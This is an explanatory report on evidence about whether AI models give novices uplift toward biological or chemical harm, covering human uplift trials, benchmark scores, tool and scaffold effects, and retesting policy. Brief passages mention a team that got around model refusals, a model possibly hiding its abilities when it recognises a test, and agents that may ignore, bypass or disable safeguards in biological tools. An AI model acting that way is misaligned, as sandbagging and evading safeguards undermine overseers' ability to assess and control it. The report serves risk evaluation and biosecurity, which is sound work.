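SecureBio and RAND tested agents that worked alone, so their scores don't measure how much an AI system would help a person. Other researchers have studied this by giving some people a language model and the internet, and others only the internet. Beginners with a model did much better than those without one on most biology tasks done at a computer. In the only large trial in a physical laboratory, beginners with a model completed the main set of tasks about as often as those without one, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

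### Why both groups have the internet

People without an AI system would still search the web, read papers and watch videos. Anthropic, which has run several of these trials, therefore compares its models with the internet, as the most easily accessible alternative. The uplift is the difference in results between the group given a model and the group given only the internet.

These trials compare people who have a model with people who don't, rather than comparing one model with and without tools. A trial with two groups therefore can't separate the model's contribution from that of its tools.

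Measuring how much the tools add to a model's uplift would take a third group. Suppose 20% of people succeed with only the internet, 30% with a chat model as well, and 45% with an agent that uses the same model but can also run code. The uplift is 10 percentage points from the chat model and 25 from the agent, so the tools and the scaffold add 15. Most of the published trials have no such third group.

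### Two studies from 2024

In RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams played attackers and planned a biological attack on paper. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models. The 36 participants included experts, students and novices. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Graders scored the plans' biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale.

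Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, according to AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications. Teams with one of the two models scored 0.12 points higher than teams without a model, and teams with the other scored 0.56 points lower. Chance could easily explain all of these differences (p = 0.64 for the average). RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

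This result is weak evidence that the models were no help. There were few teams, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were sensitive to who was in each one. The participants also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. A separate team that specialised in getting around refusals scored highest, so refusals may have held the others back, though this is only one team's result.

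OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study than RAND's, with shorter tasks. In it, 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course answered questions about creating a biological threat. The study randomly assigned people within each group to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. At least some participants used a research version of GPT-4 with weaker safeguards, so refusals were probably less of a problem than in RAND's study.

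Graders scored the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness, and the students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. OpenAI described this as "at most a mild uplift" and not conclusive. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, a comparison of two groups of 25 people would have a margin of error of about 1.1 points, larger than any of these gains.

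Anthropic later ran smaller planning trials with Claude. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), one trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan. The AI group used Claude without its safeguards, and Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. Claude helped somewhat, but Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would make it fail in practice.

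### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could carry out laboratory work, which a written plan doesn't show. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

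The participants worked on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to make a virus in a laboratory. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks biologically unconnected. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

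The main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of those with only the internet (6.6%).

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing human cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. The 13.5-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 17 points and statistically significant, but this excludes 25 people who dropped out or attended too few sessions. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

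### What such low completion rates can show

Hong and colleagues sized the trial assuming that about 19% of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40% with AI. Forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had far less chance of detecting a benefit than planned.

The researchers calculated the trial's chance of detecting two possible effects. If AI doubled the odds of success, the completion rate would rise from the internet group's 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would have detected the difference only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the rate would rise to about 17%, and the chance of detecting the difference would be 73%. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but it would probably have missed a benefit that nearly doubled the completion rate. The team's summary, Active Site's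 *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, expresses only "some confidence" that there was no large effect.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model that combined all five tasks and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that a person with AI would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as someone without it. If the model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), so AI could have reduced the success rate or more than doubled it. Under the same model, the probability that AI helped at all is 85.5%.

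The practical effect of a ratio of 1.42 depends on the starting rate. It would raise a 10% success rate to about 14%, and a 50% rate to 71%.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of these steps, more people with AI than without it completed the step. The comparisons are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, and this weakens the evidence. In a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further is 81% to 96%, depending on the task. AI may have helped people start and make progress without helping many of them finish within eight weeks.

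### The tools in the laboratory trial

Participants in the AI group could switch between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and the Gemini 2.5 series. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants could upload photographs, and everyone had been given a four-hour training session that covered image and document features. When Hong and colleagues describe the AI group's access, they don't specify whether the models could search the web or run code. Participants could search the web themselves and paste the results into the chat, so a lack of web search would have mattered less than a lack of code execution.

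The trial had no group that used the same models with different tools, so it doesn't measure how much tools add to uplift. Hong and colleagues also caution against applying their estimate to systems with more scaffolding and tools.

Better tools might have helped most with the DNA-cloning task, where the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than people without it, but they didn't request the right ones any sooner. A program that checked each sequence might have prevented some of these errors, but even with tools, the best models in LABBench2 failed about half of the sequence tasks.

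### Novices at a computer

The results were very different when the work could be done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight benchmarks. Ten people without a science or engineering background, such as English and film graduates, answered questions from six of the benchmarks, alternating between using AI and working without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and programming experience, and did longer tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for most questions to 13 hours for the longest task.

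People in the AI condition could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, in the second half of the study, Claude Opus 4. Once an hour, they could also use Gemini Deep Research, an agent that browses the web and writes reports. The table shows the average scores that Zhang and colleagues report in their text.

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI | Experts | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
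| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% |
| ABC-Bench fragment design | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long virology design task | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The score for AI alone on the pathogen test is an average over several models. The other three scores appear to be for the best model.

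After adjusting for differences between participants and questions, Zhang and colleagues estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This is a large gain, to about 3.5 times the accuracy without AI. They describe it as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, with and without AI. Its confidence interval is 2.63 to 6.87, so the gain is unlikely to be due to luck.

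Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90 minutes on most tests. The comparison between novices with and without AI is fairer, though the results on six of the benchmarks depend on how ten people used the models. Those ten alternated between conditions in a fixed order instead of a random one.

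### When the models did better alone

On most tests with a score for AI alone, the best model scored higher than novices using AI. For the question-based tests, the researchers gave the models a single prompt, apparently without tools. The novices could consult several models, search the web and use Deep Research, yet they scored 18 points lower on LAB-Bench. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the novices often relied too little on the models. If so, a better research tool will help novices only when they trust and use its answers.

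The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with AI beat the best model by about 7 points. The test had 18 questions, so the gap was about one question. The researchers stopped that part of the study early because some participants had found the questions posted online. A few LAB-Bench questions were online too, but the researchers continued that part and asked participants not to look at the answers.

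On the long virology design task, participants with AI scored about the same as those without it. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the researchers had given everyone the main scientific paper they needed. If they are right, some of AI's help to novices comes from finding the right source, which is also where models gain most from search tools. The result is tentative because it comes from a single task with only 15 participants, and the prompt accidentally left out part of the assignment.

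According to the paper's abstract, 89.6% of participants with AI reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. The researchers searched the participants' written comments for signs of difficulty and found that 10.4% mentioned some. The 89.6% are the rest, so they may include participants who had trouble with the safeguards but didn't write about it.

### The UK institute's findings

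The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes a similar benefit for written work. People without expertise who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of people who had only the internet. The institute doesn't give the internet group's success rate, but if it were 20%, the rate with AI would be about 54%.

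The institute counts a protocol as infeasible if it scores below 5 on a 10-point scale, which means it lacks at least one essential component. The institute tried some of the AI-written protocols in a laboratory to check that the scale predicts whether they work. This makes its scores more meaningful than a grader's opinion alone, but a novice might still be unable to follow a protocol rated feasible.

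The institute reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. It doesn't publish how many people took part, how many succeeded or how people without AI did on the same tasks, so the finding doesn't show whether AI made success more likely.

In the institute's studies, people who used the model more during an experiment were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much people used AI and their success at growing cells. Neither result shows the effect of heavier use, because motivated people may both ask more questions and work harder, and people who are stuck may ask more questions because they are failing.

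The other published laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, was too small to be conclusive. Ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a harmless exercise with bacteria, using either AI and the internet or the internet alone. The results slightly favoured AI but were not statistically significant.

### Why the gains may not reach the bench

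One likely reason is that a model can produce the whole answer to a written task. Participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues received detailed questions, mostly written by experts, and could paste them into a model and copy the reply. Participants in the study by Hong and colleagues got only a goal. They had to work out what to ask, recognise when the model's advice was wrong, which is hard for a beginner, and do the work by hand.

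A project can also fail at a step where AI doesn't help. Suppose that people with only the internet plan an experiment well half the time and successfully carry out a good plan 10% of the time, so 5% succeed overall. If AI raises the rate of good planning to 90% but doesn't improve how often people carry out a good plan, 9% succeed. A test of planning alone would show a gain of 40 percentage points. In a laboratory trial with 75 people in each group, about seven people would succeed instead of four, a difference too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

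Hong and colleagues suggest that much of the missing skill is tacit and easier to learn by watching someone. Both of their groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. But tacit skill can't be the whole explanation. Growing cells depends heavily on careful handling and a trained eye, yet more than half of the internet group succeeded at it, and AI seemed to help most with this task. Few people completed DNA cloning, which involves much more sequence analysis, and the AI group was no more likely to finish it.

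The laboratory trial also gave people without AI more time to catch up. They had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could learn from each failed experiment. On most of the questions in Zhang and colleagues' study, people without AI had 90 minutes and no feedback on whether an answer was right. This could explain why AI seemed to speed up progress in the laboratory more than it raised the number of people who finished.

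The small number of successes may also make the gap between the two kinds of study look larger than it is. Hong and colleagues' interval includes a doubling of the success rate on a typical task, which would be a substantial effect.

### Trials with newer models and agents

Some 2026 trials have used newer models, but for written work. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to a limited group of partners in April 2026. In one, participants wrote a virology protocol. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, an unofficial summary, the protocols averaged 4.3 critical failures when participants used Mythos Preview, 6.5 when they used the older Claude Opus 4.6, and 11.6 when they had only the internet.

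This trial also seems to have included a group that used the model as an agent. *Section 2*, another unofficial summary, gives average scores ranging from 0.27 for the internet-only group to 0.68 for the group with the agent. The difference of 0.41 combines the effects of the model, its tools and its scaffold. A comparison with people who used the same model as an ordinary chatbot would show the effect of the tools and scaffold, if the groups were otherwise alike. These figures are provisional because accounts of the system card disagree on some of the scores.

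No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published. Active Site argues for repeating such trials as models improve, and beginners may also get better at using the models. A repeat could add a third group that uses the same model with code execution and DNA-design software. If that group made fewer mistakes in the cloning task, that would be direct evidence that tools can increase uplift in the laboratory.

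## 2025 and 2026: what tool gains say about weapons

No laboratory trial has tested 2026 models, so judgments about whether newer agents make a biological or chemical attack more likely have to rely mostly on benchmark scores. Researchers disagree about how much a higher score with tools should count. Some argue that scores with tools are the right ones to use, because people who want to misuse a model will have tools too. Sceptics answer that benchmarks don't test whether someone can get materials, do the physical work and keep a long project going. Others think that failing a test with good tools is fairly strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but that passing is much weaker evidence that it has one.

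### Testing with the tools an attacker would have

According to SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, test scores are typically lower bounds on what a model can do. A tester usually tries one set of tools and a few prompts. A motivated user can spend longer, add web search or other software, and train the model further on specialist data. A score without tools would then understate what that user could get from the model. Liu and colleagues recommend that tests of agents include a range of relevant tools. A score is a lower bound only if leaked answers haven't inflated it.

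The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July brief from an industry body of AI developers, applies the argument to specialist biological software. The Forum warns that an agent and a biological tool together may have capabilities that testers miss when they examine each alone, and it asks developers to test them in combination. It expects two kinds of harm. Agents may let people use software they could not operate themselves, and they may help experts design something more dangerous than they could before.

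The Forum supports the first of these two claims by citing the RAND study in which agents chose and ran biological tools. For the second, it lists ways that harm could happen but gives no test results.

### What benchmarks leave out

Epoch AI examined the sceptical position in 2025, after Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. It then assessed how well all these tests addressed two objections.

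One objection is that some skills, such as handling cells without contaminating them, are learned only through physical work and can't be measured by a written test. The other is that a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to set up unnoticed. Both rest on the point that a design has to be tested and corrected in the physical world, which computer work can't replace. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), an essay from the University of Virginia, similarly argues that what matters is what a person can do at the bench, including the small decisions that come up during the work.

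Epoch AI thinks the objections are valid but may be overstated. Expert virologists don't seem to treat manual skill as a much bigger obstacle than other obstacles. Some tacit knowledge isn't manual, so a high score on a test like the Virology Capabilities Test is still some evidence of that knowledge. Many people also have access to a laboratory already. Epoch AI concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but that the risk was plausible enough to justify Anthropic's precautions.

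Sceptics also cite organisation as an obstacle, but the Frontier Model Forum suggests that agents could help by coordinating tasks and adapting plans when circumstances change. This would make a project easier to run even if the science stayed just as hard. No study described so far has tested this for a physical project.

Newer benchmarks cover more of the everyday difficulties of laboratory work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argued that benchmarks built from images chosen for scientific papers may leave out the failed experiments and unclear images that scientists regularly deal with. The new tasks answer part of the objection, but the agents still only interpret results that someone else produced.

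The sceptics are right that a high score doesn't show that an attack is feasible. A higher score may still indicate more risk, because a person who already has the skills and the laboratory may lack only what the model supplies. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, accounts for this in its risk ratings, which depend on what a system can do, who can get access to it and how serious the consequences could be.

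### Why failing is better evidence than passing

SecureBio accepts that benchmarks are imperfect but defends them by comparing them with the alternatives, ranking the evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it can contribute | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical arguments | Reasons to take a risk seriously | Unlikely to convince a sceptic |
| Benchmarks and other computer tests | Cheap, repeatable comparisons between models | Poorly understood link to real harm |
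| Uplift trials in real laboratories | Direct evidence of whether AI helps people | A large one costs millions of dollars |
| Attacks and near misses | Evidence of actual harm | Too late, and AI's role is hard to prove |

Building a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but running it on each new model costs much less. SecureBio thinks benchmarks are particularly useful for ruling out risks. If a model scores badly even when testers have tried hard to get its best performance, it probably doesn't pose the corresponding risk. Epoch AI reached a similar view, calling low scores a good sign and high scores "highly ambiguous".

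An invented example shows why. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice with some dangerous task. A model that could help would pass a test with good tools 95% of the time. A model that couldn't help would still pass 30% of the time, perhaps because it knows the facts but can't guide anyone through the work. Then

chance it could help, after a pass = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44

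chance it could help, after a failure = (0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.70) = 0.018

A pass leaves open whether the model could help, while a failure reduces the chance that it could from 20% to about 2%. If the testers leave out important tools, a model that could help might fail 40% of the time, and a model that couldn't help might fail 90% of the time. A failure would then reduce the chance that the model could help only to 10%. Good tools therefore matter far more for ruling out a capability than for finding one.

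Even 2% may be too high. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model does far more harm than wrongly restricting a harmless one. If it were 100 times as bad, safeguards would be worthwhile whenever the chance that a model is dangerous was above about 1%. A developer could combine several tests to bring that chance below 1%, but only if the tests don't all fail for the same reason, such as a missing tool.

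*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent may demonstrate dangerous capabilities even when it fails the task. An agent that does all the difficult work but saves its answer in the wrong format can get the same zero as one that never started, so testers have to read the transcripts to tell them apart. A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks an ability either, and SecureBio adds that a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.

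SecureBio was similarly cautious about what high scores mean in one of its pre-release reports. It described models with strong reasoning but blind spots on dual-use topics, and concluded that their potential to help experts plan "remains a critical biosecurity consideration". That conclusion is a reason to take precautions, but it is not a claim that the models would make an attack succeed.

Uplift trials can also be misleading. SecureBio warns that people may read a null result as "no risk" when the trial was too small to detect a risk, or its tasks were too different from the real threat. SecureBio considered only the laboratory trial with 153 beginners large enough, and even that trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

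SecureBio proposes linking trials to benchmarks. In the laboratory trial, for example, models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences. Researchers could write benchmark questions that test for the same mistakes and check whether models that score higher also help people more. If so, researchers could use the benchmark instead of running a new trial each time a developer releases a model or adds a tool. Nobody has established such a link yet. SecureBio named the connection between scores and real-world risk as one of its priorities for 2026.

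### When tools improve one step in a chain

A weapons project has many steps, and a benchmark usually tests one of them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend writing tasks that match separate steps on a path to harm, so that the scores together give some information about the whole path.

Suppose a project has four steps, and the chances of succeeding at each on the first try are 50% for planning, 20% for design on a computer, 50% for getting materials and 20% for laboratory work. If the steps are independent,

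chance of finishing = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

or 1%. Now tools raise the design step from 20% to 80%. A benchmark for that step would show a gain of 60 points. The chance of finishing rises from 1% to 4%, which is only 3 points but four times as high. Someone who is worried about a rare disaster will care about the factor of four, especially if many people might try. Someone who wants to know whether a particular person would succeed will see that the answer is still "probably not".

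The other steps limit how much the tools can help. Even with perfect design, the chance of finishing would be 5%. If the person can't get materials, it is zero with or without tools.

Retries change the picture. If each try is independent and the person can tell when one has failed, then

chance of success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance on a single try. Five tries at a step with a 20% chance succeed 67% of the time.

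| Tries allowed | Finish without tools | Finish with tools | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at every step | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Five at laboratory work | 3.4% | 13.4% | 10.1 | 4.0 |
| Five at design | 3.4% | 5.0% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Five at both | 11.3% | 16.8% | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The same design tool adds more than three times as many points when the person can repeat the laboratory work as when they have a single attempt. It adds less if they can repeat the design, because they would often have succeeded without the tool by trying again. A gain measured on a single attempt can therefore overstate or understate the tool's effect on the project, depending on which steps the person can retry.

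The formula assumes that the person notices each failure. A beginner may not know that a design is faulty until weeks of laboratory work have failed. A program that checks designs would let them retry at once. In this example, five tries raise the chance of success at the design step from 20% to 67%, even though no single attempt is more likely to succeed. In SecureBio's robot test, a model corrected its code after seeing each error message, which shows how much this kind of checking can matter.

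Retries also help less when the same misunderstanding causes every failure. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, yet few finished the core tasks.

Assuming that the steps are independent can mislead in the other direction, because people who are good at one step tend to be good at others. Suppose half the people attempting a two-step project succeed at each step 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% for each step, and multiplying the two averages suggests that 25% of people will finish. But 41% will, almost all of them from the skilled half. Multiplying average scores can therefore hide a small group for whom one improved step would make a large difference.

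### Search results and software the user can't operate

How much a model's tools improve a person's chances of success depends on what the person could do without the model. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 research questions without tools and 85 with web search. If a person with a browser could have found 23 of those 25 extra answers, giving the model search adds only two answers the person couldn't have found, though it may save them a lot of time.

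This may have been roughly the situation in RAND (2024), where teams planned an attack on paper. The researchers found that the models' problematic answers "generally mirror information readily available on the internet". Epoch AI makes a related criticism of ProtocolQA, that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

The argument is weaker for someone who doesn't know what to look for or can't judge what they find. Novices with only the internet scored about 5% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so a browser alone doesn't enable someone to find the answers. But models have scored well on that test without search, so much of the help they give a novice may come from their training rather than from search.

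Specialist software is different because a person may have it and be unable to use it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, users of advanced biological tools often have to prepare input files, type commands, interpret technical output and combine several programs. Suppose a design program gives a useful result 60% of the time when run correctly, and an AI agent runs it correctly half the time. For a beginner who can't run the program, using the agent raises the chance of a useful result from zero to 30%. An expert who could already run it would mainly save time.

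Lee and colleagues conclude that agents can manage initial interactions with such tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. But they didn't test whether the agents' protein designs worked. The beginner in the example would also have to recognise the 30% of results that are useful, or make and test all of them. The study supports the concern about access more than any particular amount of uplift, and RAND calls for further tests of agents' design abilities.

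### Which questions still separate one model from another

A tool gain is informative only if the questions are at the right level of difficulty. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker on the same scale. In its simplest version,

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

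A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If tools raise the model's ability by 1 unit, that chance rises to 73%. The same improvement raises the chance from 98.2% to only 99.3% on a question 4 units easier, and from 1.8% to 4.7% on a question 4 units harder. The size of a tool gain therefore depends on how difficult the questions are, and a small gain on an easy benchmark is poor evidence that the tools do little.

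RAND researchers used this method to study what models can do now that they couldn't before. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, though some difficult ones still distinguish between models. It also finds that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks. This is evidence that higher scores reflect more than progress on textbook questions. Sceptics can still object that better performance on such tasks may not make a physical project more likely to succeed.

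A second RAND paper, *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents*, covers how policymakers should interpret tests of agents. It draws on RAND's own evaluations to argue that how a test is defined, designed, run, scored and documented affects what the result implies about risk, and that testers often don't state these choices. The treatment of refusals in ABC-Bench is a good example, because it decided whether Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first or sixth on fragment design. Scores that exclude refusals are closer to what someone might achieve if they got around the safeguards.

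### Chemistry

Almost all of this evidence is about biology. Epoch AI identified the three public benchmarks that appear most often in developers' risk tests, and it describes only one of them, WMDP, as covering chemistry. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, and Epoch AI suggests this is because researchers designed it mainly to help models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge. OpenAI left its results on the chemistry questions out of the deep research card.

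The chemistry agents provide better evidence about tools but hardly any about weapons. Their large gains were on ordinary research questions, and someone who could already use the reaction software would have gained little from an agent. The ChemCrow researchers also did not test how much their agent helps non-experts.

The chain of steps may also differ for a chemical weapon. A chemical doesn't reproduce, so the harm depends on how much someone can make, and getting materials and working at scale are probably larger obstacles than in biology. If so, better planning would raise the chance of success less. But this argument is theoretical, the weakest kind of evidence in SecureBio's ranking. None of the human trials described here tested whether AI helps people with chemistry, so the biology results can't settle the question.

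### Tools added after a model was tested

Developers usually test a model before release, but they and their users can keep connecting it to new tools afterward. The earlier results may then no longer apply, even though the model itself has not changed.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) measured how much such changes matter across more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks in which agents operated specialist models. The information given to the agent affected its score more than its language model or budget did. A larger budget helped mainly when the agent had enough information or a large enough model to use it well, and otherwise could lower the score. A user who adds a good manual might therefore gain more than one who switches to a newer model.

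Prompting agents to check their own work barely changed how much they did so, but giving them a dedicated tool for it changed this a lot. So an agent that was careless in testing may become more careful once someone adds a checking tool. Checking is also what makes retries useful, as the chain of steps showed.

About 54% of the variation in scores came from chance differences between runs of the same set-up. Averaging ten runs of each set-up would reduce that share to about 10%. A developer that tests a new tool only once may therefore mistake luck for a gain, or miss a real gain.

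*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that switching between four scaffolds moved one model's score by as much as 0.267 and changed the ranking of three models. The tasks were not about biology, and each combination of model and scaffold was tested on only 15 of them, so the largest change amounts to four tasks and could be partly chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that a new scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without improving its overall score. A model could therefore become able to do a task that used to block an entire weapons project, even if its average score stayed the same.

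The simplest precaution is to leave a margin between a model's score and the level that would trigger stronger safeguards, but no single margin suits every task. A margin of 10 points would have covered the 1 point that browsing added to deep research's score on ProtocolQA, but not the 15 to 26 points that tools added on average on LABBench2, or the 66 points that reaction software added to GPT-4o's score on predicting reaction products.

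A developer could estimate the margin for each task by giving the model the output a perfect tool would return. Gao and colleagues did this by giving GPT-5.1 the right database record. If the model still fails, a better tool of that kind is unlikely to help. If it succeeds, the missing tool was the main obstacle, and the developer should expect someone to supply it.

Developers also need to decide when to test again. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind once aimed to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both conditions concern training, so connecting a finished model to new laboratory software would not have met either. A new tool that sends commands to laboratory equipment or runs biological design software would be a good reason to test again, even if the model itself has not changed. Epoch AI also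 suggests repeating more thorough studies, such as laboratory trials, perhaps every six months.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reassessing these risks continuously. It also recommends monitoring agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread over many tool calls. It advises against relying on safeguards inside the biological tools, since experiments suggest that agents may ignore, bypass or disable them. When a new tool proves dangerous, a company that runs its own model can add a restriction, but a developer that has released its model's weights publicly can't add one to the copies already in use. That developer's tests before release therefore have to allow for tools that don't exist yet.
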